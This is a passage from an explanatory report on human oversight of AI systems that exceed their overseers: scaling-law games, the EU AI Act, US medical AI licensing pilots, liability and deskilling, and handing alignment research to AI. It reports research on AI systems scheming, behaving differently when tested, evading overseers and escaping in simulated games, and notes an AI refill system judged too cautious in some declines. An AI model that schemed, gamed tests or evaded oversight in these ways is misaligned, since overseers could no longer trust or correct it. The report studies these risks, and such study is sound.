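A physician cannot tell whether that proof's assumptions hold for her patient, so she cannot use it to treat disagreement as a sign that the system is right. This method also gives her no argument, critique or other evidence about any particular answer. Developers need correct answers to calculate the PGR, so they can measure it only on old tasks, not on the new ones where they would most want to use it.

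### What happens as the gap widens

All these methods get harder as the system moves further ahead of its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, in each of which one player acted as the overseer and the other side tried to defeat it. They described the models' strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The chance that an overseer wins is

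1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

If the opponent is 400 points stronger at the game itself, the overseer wins one time in 11. But a model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues estimated how the two are related. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability.

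| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate did best partly because stronger models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge. In the code game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. But a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so debate's higher figure may be a poor measure of how well the judging worked. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would really argue against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

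The table allows for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best result in each game, and found that success rates fell further when the system at the end of the chain was stronger.

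These figures come from simplified games between older models, so they are not estimates of how often oversight would fail in a hospital or a laboratory. Still, they fall far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000.

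## Human oversight rules, licences, liability and loss of skill

People find it harder to oversee an AI system the more its abilities exceed their own, yet lawmakers and medical associations have mostly responded to AI by requiring human oversight. Their rules determine whether the physician with the lung scan may accept the system's answer, and who is responsible for the result if she does.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

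The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some that screen job applicants and many that help diagnose disease. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an answer in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The developer must enable her to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

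The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not require a person to approve every answer. The strictest rule is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

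These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider builds and explains. But the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and that may have more effect than a warning in the manual on how carefully she checks the system's answers.

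The article also warns about relying on a system too much but does not mention relying on it too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and a general warning against relying on AI too much could make such people's decisions worse.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green (2021) argues that rules of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required of them. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do so as the policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The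 agency and the supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Experiments in medicine support much of the first claim. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors misled physicians who had trained in evaluating AI answers. A physician can be aware of automation bias without knowing which of the system's answers are wrong. Her power to override the system improves accuracy only if she meets the review condition.

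The case for keeping human oversight is stronger for gross errors. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, says that a delegate at the American Medical Association's annual meeting in June 2026 described an AI program that had misread a laboratory report. The program gave the patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, as 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. An HbA1c of 11.2% would be very high, but the number was actually the patient's haemoglobin, for which 11.2 is at most slightly low. Anyone who looked at the original report could have seen the mistake without being a better diagnostician than the program.

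A person can also stop a system that has started to fail on many patients at once, which takes much less skill than correcting it case by case. She only has to notice a change, such as a jump in the share of scans it flags. Green's argument therefore counts more against rules that rely on a reviewer to correct individual answers than against rules that let someone switch a system off.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work before the public reviews and approves the plan. A hospital could do the equivalent by measuring how many of the system's errors its physicians correct and how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones. Article 14 does not require these measurements.

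### Three arrangements for medicine

The United States has no single rule on when medical AI may act alone. The American Medical Association, the country's largest association of physicians, wants a physician to stay in charge. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have proposed a federal licence for AI systems that work without a physician reviewing each case. Utah has allowed companies to test AI on patients under temporary agreements.

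| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician in charge | The treating physician | Published safety data and her own knowledge of the patient | She stops using the tool or overrides it |
| Federal licence | A new federal office, then each clinic that uses the system | Examinations, a supervised trial period and later monitoring | The licence expires after one or two years unless renewed |
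| Utah pilots | The state's AI office together with its licensing division | The company's data, outside clinical review and agreement with physicians | The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |

#### Keeping a physician in charge

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a policy on AI tools that act autonomously or semi-autonomously in diagnosis, prescribing and other care. The policy is a lobbying position and has no legal force. According to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, such tools must be "used at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy. The AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

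This wording is looser than a demand that a physician sign off on every answer, though people often read it that way. A physician could direct a tool to renew a patient's blood pressure tablets for a year without looking at any of the individual renewals. The association has ordered a study of licences for autonomous AI, so its position may change. A representative of the American Academy of Family Physicians supported AI whose output physicians can verify, but argued for more study before any resolution.

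The policy has the advantage of leaving the decision to someone who knows the patient. But each physician has to judge a system's reliability with little evidence of her own, and one who sees 30 patients a week with a given condition will take years to notice an error that affects one in 1,000. The association has a stricter rule for AI that insurers use to review claims, which it wants audited at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially. The same rule would suit diagnostic tools, since past performance may be a poor guide to how an updated system performs.

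#### A licence for the AI system

In a proposal published in *JAMA* on 29 April 2026, Bergman and his co-authors define autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care independently, "without per-case clinician review" (reproduced in Hodges, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, 2026). They consider the existing federal rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems" (reported in Axios, *Future of Health Care*, 2026). A company can change an AI model every few months, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

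Bergman explained the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, and clinicians would review its cases. If it did well on a set number of patients, it would receive a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Cases that looked serious or fell outside its range would go to a person.

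Congress would have to create a federal office to run this scheme, funded by fees from developers. Each clinic would also have to test the system on its own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning that the good results a supplier reports may not carry over to another hospital.

The supervised period is probably the more informative test, because examinations use written questions with the facts already selected. But if the system is better than the clinicians judging it, their judgments are an unreliable answer key. Emanuel also argued, in the August 2026 *JAMA* essay he co-wrote, that physicians who correct a superior system may make care worse. The two positions are compatible if the clinicians act as examiners during the supervised period and the clinic compares their verdicts with what later happens to patients.

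Bergman's main argument for letting AI act alone is that there are not enough physicians. An AI assistant lets each physician see more patients, but the number of physicians still limits the total. He has in mind a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A patient there may be choosing between an AI system and a wait of several weeks, so the system could help her even if it were somewhat worse than a physician. But Leif Knight, a delegate at the American Medical Association's meeting, warned that poorer communities in this situation could end up with "algorithmic care" while other patients continued to see physicians.

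In the interview, Bergman describes licence renewal every one or two years and continuous monitoring, but no procedure for revoking a licence early. If a system started to fail a month after renewal, a clinic could stop using it, but other clinics with the same version would need to hear about the problem quickly.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a competing model bill from a policy think tank, would move faster. It would guarantee a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and create a two-year provisional licence. Companies would need a plan for continuing patients' care if a service closed. The deadline would limit bureaucratic delay, but 90 days is too short to learn whether a spot the system cleared was harmless, so most of the evidence would have to come from the provisional period.

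#### Utah's pilots

Utah's best-known pilot is with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state does not enforce certain professional conduct rules against the company as long as it keeps to the agreement. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

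To renew a prescription, a patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI matches the name and the drug, then checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. It can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug a clinician has already prescribed, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic's AI was expected to renew prescriptions without sign-off, but it did not do so for at least the first seven months of its pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. In the second phase, the AI would send renewals directly and the company would check 10% of cases. The third phase would rely on random sampling.

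In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would be satisfied with about 22.

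The 97% agreement figure is probably too high. Second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the figure but not lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing recommendations that the AI had already made. The state has started an independent review. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might spare patients some delay, but it would also make the earlier results a weaker guide to how the system behaves.

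The state has made its test for moving to the second phase harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, which was fewer than two per drug on average for the 191 drugs on the list. Now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately, and the office still has to approve the change. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate for that group was below 1.2%. This is useful evidence for drugs where a mistake does little harm, but weak evidence for a drug where a wrong renewal could be fatal. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

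In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care, according to the health law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Physician review addressed the immediate safety concern but not the objection to the later phases. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

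About three months into the pilot, the office said in its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new decision.

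Utah has gone further with acne by letting Nolla Health's AI write a patient's first prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review once physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of its mandatory stops across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. If there is a severe adverse event, full review resumes immediately.

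The answer-key problem arises here too. Requiring 95% agreement with physicians makes sense for a system that is about as good as they are, but it can exclude a better one. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the physician is right 90% of the time, the system is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in only 89% of cases, so the system fails the test even though it is more accurate. Utah's use of two physicians offers a partial remedy, because the state could compare how often the AI agrees with each physician with how often the physicians agree with each other.

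### What jurors think of a doctor who overrides AI

Under each of these arrangements, someone can still sue when a patient is harmed. Utah requires a licensed physician's name on every prescription its pilots issue, even when the AI sends it directly. The Doctronic agreement protects the named physician from some forms of state discipline, but patients keep their right to sue.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used simulated cases to test how AI affects a radiologist's chance of losing a malpractice suit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes their results, published in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient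 died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient.

Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bettelheim does not give the shares for those comparison groups, and the 72.9% and 78.7% alone do not show how much the AI's flag mattered, because many jurors would probably side with a badly injured patient anyway. A simulated case also leaves out much of a real dispute, which may include months of expert evidence and often ends in a settlement.

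Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense because even an accurate system can raise many false alarms. If one scan in 20 shows a cancer and the system is right on 90% of scans with cancer and 90% of those without, it raises about two false alarms for every cancer it finds. Knowing this can help a juror see why a careful radiologist might reject a flag, rather than assume that she ignored a nearly certain diagnosis.

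Bettelheim also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators. The researchers suggest that this is because people see the physician as in control of the technology. If so, the power to override the AI, which Article 14 protects, could also make physicians easier to blame.

### How liability can make a doctor defer against her judgment

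In the earlier example, a missed cancer was ten times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, so a biopsy was worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer was above about 9%. Suppose the system flags a spot, but an old film convinces the physician that the chance of cancer is only 4%, so she should not order the biopsy. But suppose the risk of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer 30 times as bad for her as a needless biopsy, because the system's flag will be in the record if she turns out to be wrong. Her own threshold then falls to about 3%, so she orders the biopsy.

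If she did this for 1,000 such patients, 40 of the biopsies would find cancer and 960 would be needless. Finding 40 cancers prevents as much harm as 400 needless biopsies would cause, so her patients would be worse off overall, even though each decision protected her. Bernstein calls this kind of overcorrection "defensive medicine" and expects it to raise costs and cause anxiety.

Liability pushes a physician mainly towards accepting the system's flags, because she is unlikely to face a lawsuit for ordering a test after the system has cleared a scan. This can help if she tends to give a superior system too little weight, since fear of a lawsuit will make her accept some correct flags that she would otherwise have rejected. But it also discourages her from rejecting a flag when she has a decisive fact that the system lacked, which is when her override is most valuable.

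In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws shielding clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also called for AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. A complete shield would remove the pressure to defer, but it would also remove one of the physician's reasons to check the AI's answer. A narrower rule could protect physicians who recorded a specific reason for accepting or overriding the answer. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, but this takes time. It is easier to tell jurors the system's error rate, and doing so leaves the physician responsible for carelessness.

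### Whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens doctors' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

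*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the tool was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

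| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study does not prove that the doctors had lost skill. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed to the fall in detection. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the detection rate was lower than before the tool arrived, although that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Three months is also a short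 time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when they knew the tool was off. This would be just as bad for the patient but might be easier to reverse.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Eric Bressman, who has his own proposal for licensing medical AI, also worries about "never-skilling". A trainee who has always had the system's answer may never learn to read a scan without it. The Polish study cannot show how serious this is, because all its doctors learned their skills before the AI arrived.

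### Keeping the skill that review requires

A reviewer needs skill to catch a system's errors, but she may lose that skill by accepting its answers. Even a small loss can make her review harmful. Suppose a system is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a physician corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 4% of its right answers. She fixes 40 answers and spoils 36, a net gain of four. If her skill declines and she corrects only 30% of the errors, she fixes 30 and still spoils 36, so patients would be better off without her review. The system may also improve, and she would then need more skill for her review to help.

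Skill loss also weakens the safeguards in a pilot. Utah plans to return to full physician review after a severe adverse event. If physicians had been checking only 10% of cases, they would have ten times as many to review, possibly after months with little practice. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the August *JAMA* essay predicts that AI will erode physicians' skills. This loss would make it harder for them to keep up with AI, and would make a system's failure more dangerous because fewer people could take over.

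Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Few people can still extract square roots by hand, and this rarely matters because calculators are reliable and easy to replace. A hospital that relies on one supplier's AI is more exposed, because it would still need skilled people to read scans during an outage, handle patients unlike those the AI was tested on, and provide independent readings when it evaluates a new version.

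The most common suggestion for preventing loss of skill is regular practice without AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. But the Polish doctors were already getting regular practice, working without the tool in 47% of examinations after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If they did lose skill, alternating between aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

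Unaided work also has a drawback when the system is better than the physician. If she is right on 85% of scans and the system on 95%, reading 100 scans without the system leads to about ten more errors. The hospital can avoid most of these errors by having her read each scan first, then running the system before anyone acts. She practises on a real case, and the patient still gets the system's answer. But this takes nearly as much of her time as working without AI, and hospitals often buy these systems to save that time.

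Practice on old cases, which could also teach physicians a system's weaknesses, looks like a more promising way to preserve their skill, because mistakes harm no patients. The hospital can also regularly measure each physician's unaided accuracy, and can mix in some of the system's past errors to see how many she catches. Nobody has shown in a trial that this preserves skill over several years of work with AI. The hospital would at least learn when a physician's review had stopped helping, and could then retrain her or assign the reviews to a smaller group of specialists who read enough scans unaided to maintain their skill.

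## Handing AI safety research to AI systems

A hospital that relies on an AI system's readings eventually learns how its patients fared, though it may have to wait two years. A laboratory that relies on AI systems to judge whether its next AI system is safe may not learn that the verdict was wrong until serious harm occurs. Suppose the laboratory has trained a system more capable than any before it and worries that the system is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A schemer has a reason to behave well in tests, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than usual. The laboratory also can't test the system by giving it a chance to do serious harm.

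Much of the work is also hard to evaluate. A programmer can check that an experiment ran correctly, but competent researchers may disagree about what it implies for a more capable system in a new situation. Developers may still feel they have to hand the work over. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, will fall behind if people do all of it while AI systems speed up the building of more capable AI.

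### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (April 2025) that developers should start by automating the research that is easiest to check. His goal is an AI system that can safely do every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such a system should be no harder to build than a safe one far beyond human ability, and it could then do much of the remaining work faster than people could.

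Some alignment research produces a score, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. Other work has no single score but resembles ordinary experimental science. People can repeat the experiments and test new predictions, and scientists have a fairly good record of judging such work. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research. It includes describing dangers that no current system poses and comparing safety plans that nobody can test yet. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and the long disagreements in philosophy suggest that they are not very good at this.

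Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Automated researchers could run thousands of trials of debate and similar methods. They could study a model's internal workings for signs that it is trying to mislead people. They could also train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, to estimate how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to grade. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching his goal will not require major ideas that people cannot test. Someone would still have to combine the evidence into a judgment of risk. He considers this partly conceptual work, but he hopes people can do it without much AI help.

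Readers who replied to the essay online objected, among other things, that the test on difficulties one and two cannot distinguish a system that has learned to do good research from one that has learned to produce research that looks good to people. Both would do well wherever people can grade the answers, but only the first would do well at difficulty three.

Another reader argued that ordinary science already depends on conceptual insight. He had found two figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating each experiment would give its original figure. To resolve the conflict, someone has to realise that one experiment was not measuring what the experimenters thought. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this, further experiments can probably test it. The reader answered that this helps only when the AI system reports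 a problem. If it says a paper is missing nothing important, nobody can easily confirm that. AI critics of code and proofs have the same limitation.

Carlsmith is also reassured that companies need to judge AI work in many profitable fields, because he expects them to spend heavily on learning how to do it. A critic replied that companies can often avoid judging the work directly. An owner could let an AI run a business for a year and reward it if the profits were real and legal, even if the owner could not judge its plans. Safety research has no result like profit that people can wait for and check. Carlsmith accepted that building more capable AI may be easier to automate than making it safe, and he regards this as a reason for developers to limit how fast capabilities advance.

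### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

There is now good evidence for the first step of Carlsmith's plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this work at Anthropic to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and making up facts.

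For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, similar to the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments.

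If a model resisted pressure to lie in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

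The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests.

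Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours designing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of so many attempts also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

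The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average across six researchers. Anthropic also says that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed around 60% to 70% of the gap. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The study is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas.

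In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker system was helping to align a stronger one, which is the situation that matters most for a handover. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising its solution for the same kind of simulated conversation used to score it, and the two models were close in ability.

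People did the fuzzy part of the research. They chose the ten failures, decided how to measure them and set the criteria for success. Chen and colleagues selected these problems partly because errors would be easier to catch than in open-ended work, and they say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. For failures that nobody had noticed or that happened too rarely to measure, the agents had no metric to optimise. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it includes the qualifier "well-characterized".

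The closest evidence on fuzzy research is less encouraging. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, expert reviewers rejected both AI-written papers.

### Deferring on work that nobody can check

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, asks what a developer should do when it has to rely on AI systems for the fuzzy work as well. He uses "deferring" to mean having the systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside dangers such as reckless rival projects, and choosing a strategy. Greenblatt thinks deferring in a hurry would be extremely risky, and he would much prefer more time. But if a developer can't get more time, he thinks deferring is probably the best option.

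Under full deference, people trust the systems with everything and cannot stop them if they turn out to be seeking power. Under partial deference, people keep some of the work or some ability to stop the systems. For example, AI systems might do the alignment research while people make the strategic decisions, until later systems are good enough to make those too. A laboratory can also defer on one kind of task at a time, and Greenblatt expects this to matter well before full deference does.

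#### Why he would choose the weakest system that can do the job

Greenblatt recommends that a laboratory hand safety research to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, roughly that of top human experts, rather than to the most capable system it can build. He expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to supervise during training. They would also do less damage if someone stole them or if the laboratory had misjudged them.

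He doubts that a stronger system's extra speed would be worth the added risk. Suppose the handover requires a year's worth of human work, and people first need 90 days to prepare for it. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish 108 days after preparation begins, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish after 91 days. The laboratory would save only 17 days by using the faster system, which is harder to understand. The slower system could also spend some of its time considering whether to hand over to a stronger one, and it might be able to examine that more thoroughly than people could.

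This advice requires a suitable system. Greenblatt admits that AI systems might gain the skills needed for the work only when their abilities are far beyond human level. For example, they may have to learn from very little data, as human experts do. A system that could do this and had vastly more data than any person could quickly become much better than people at almost everything. He guesses that the work does not require such efficient learning, but he is not confident.

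#### The hope that each generation improves the next

The first systems would not have to be perfect if they could make their successors more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom wherever it starts. Suppose the first systems get 5% of important decisions badly wrong. If each generation makes 20% fewer such mistakes than the last, the rate falls to about 0.5% after ten generations. If each makes 10% more, it rises to about 13%. A small difference in how well the systems improve their successors can therefore matter more than a small difference in how good the first systems are.

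Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he does not know how hard it would be to reach. He tentatively gives well-chosen systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have about a month's lead over other dangers. This is a personal estimate, not the result of a calculation.

Greenblatt thinks judgment as good as that of thoughtful human experts would probably be enough, though those experts disagree about a lot. The systems could allow for this disagreement by combining several ways of weighing evidence. A commenter pointed out that the experts don't do this, since each acts mainly on their own view. A system that combined their views might follow a strategy none of them would endorse. Greenblatt accepted that a company might likewise insist on its own way of thinking.

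#### How he would test the systems

Greenblatt proposes testing the systems on fuzzy work whose quality people can already judge. A laboratory could remove an established field such as string theory from a system's training data and see whether the system makes sensible progress from an early starting point. The laboratory could also ask the system to reproduce research that an organisation completed but never published, or give it an easy chance to cheat and see whether it does.

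These tests use work that people can assess, so the laboratory also has to find out whether good behaviour extends to work they can't. Greenblatt suggests training some systems with poorer supervision or on shorter tasks, then testing them on harder ones. If their behaviour gets much worse, the laboratory should expect the same problem when the real system takes on tasks beyond those its own supervision covered. If the quality of supervision makes little difference, the laboratory has some reason for optimism.

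The laboratory could also run a long trial project. Suppose it plans to rely for three months on systems that work 50 times as fast as people. They would do 12.5 years' worth of work in that time. A trial one-fifth as long would take 18 days and produce 2.5 years' worth. The laboratory could supply the computing time, but people might need many months or even years to judge whether the work was good. Greenblatt considers this the main difficulty, because in conceptual research checking an answer may take almost as long as finding it.

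He assumes that someone has separately ensured that the systems are not scheming and do not behave differently when they recognise a test. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with their training or can take control of them later. These are large assumptions, since by his own estimate scheming would probably account for most of the risk that remained for a careful developer with months to prepare, and METR has already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A laboratory could use his tests to help distinguish good judgment from bad in honest systems, but not to establish that the systems are honest.

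### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that a handover could fail even if the research systems are not scheming. They describe a chain in which each generation of AI agents works with people to study the next and produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the laboratory deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors.

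Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing safety assessment with unnoticed errors than about a laboratory finding no way to make the next generation of AI systems safe, because that laboratory would at least know it had failed. Scientists usually correct their errors over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. They could be wrong for decades without causing a disaster, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may cause one before it can correct the error.

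Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument depends on whether mistakes in AI-written research are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be.

| Reason | Why people may miss the errors |
|---|---|
| Pressure to win approval | Training rewards research that human judges like, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that judges overlook. |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | An agent may do something no person would, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` where the model being tested can see it. |
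| Shared origins | Agents with the same training may all make the same mistake. |
| Volume | An assessment may rest on so many studies that people cannot see how they depend on each other. |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | A safety argument may use ideas that people cannot follow. |

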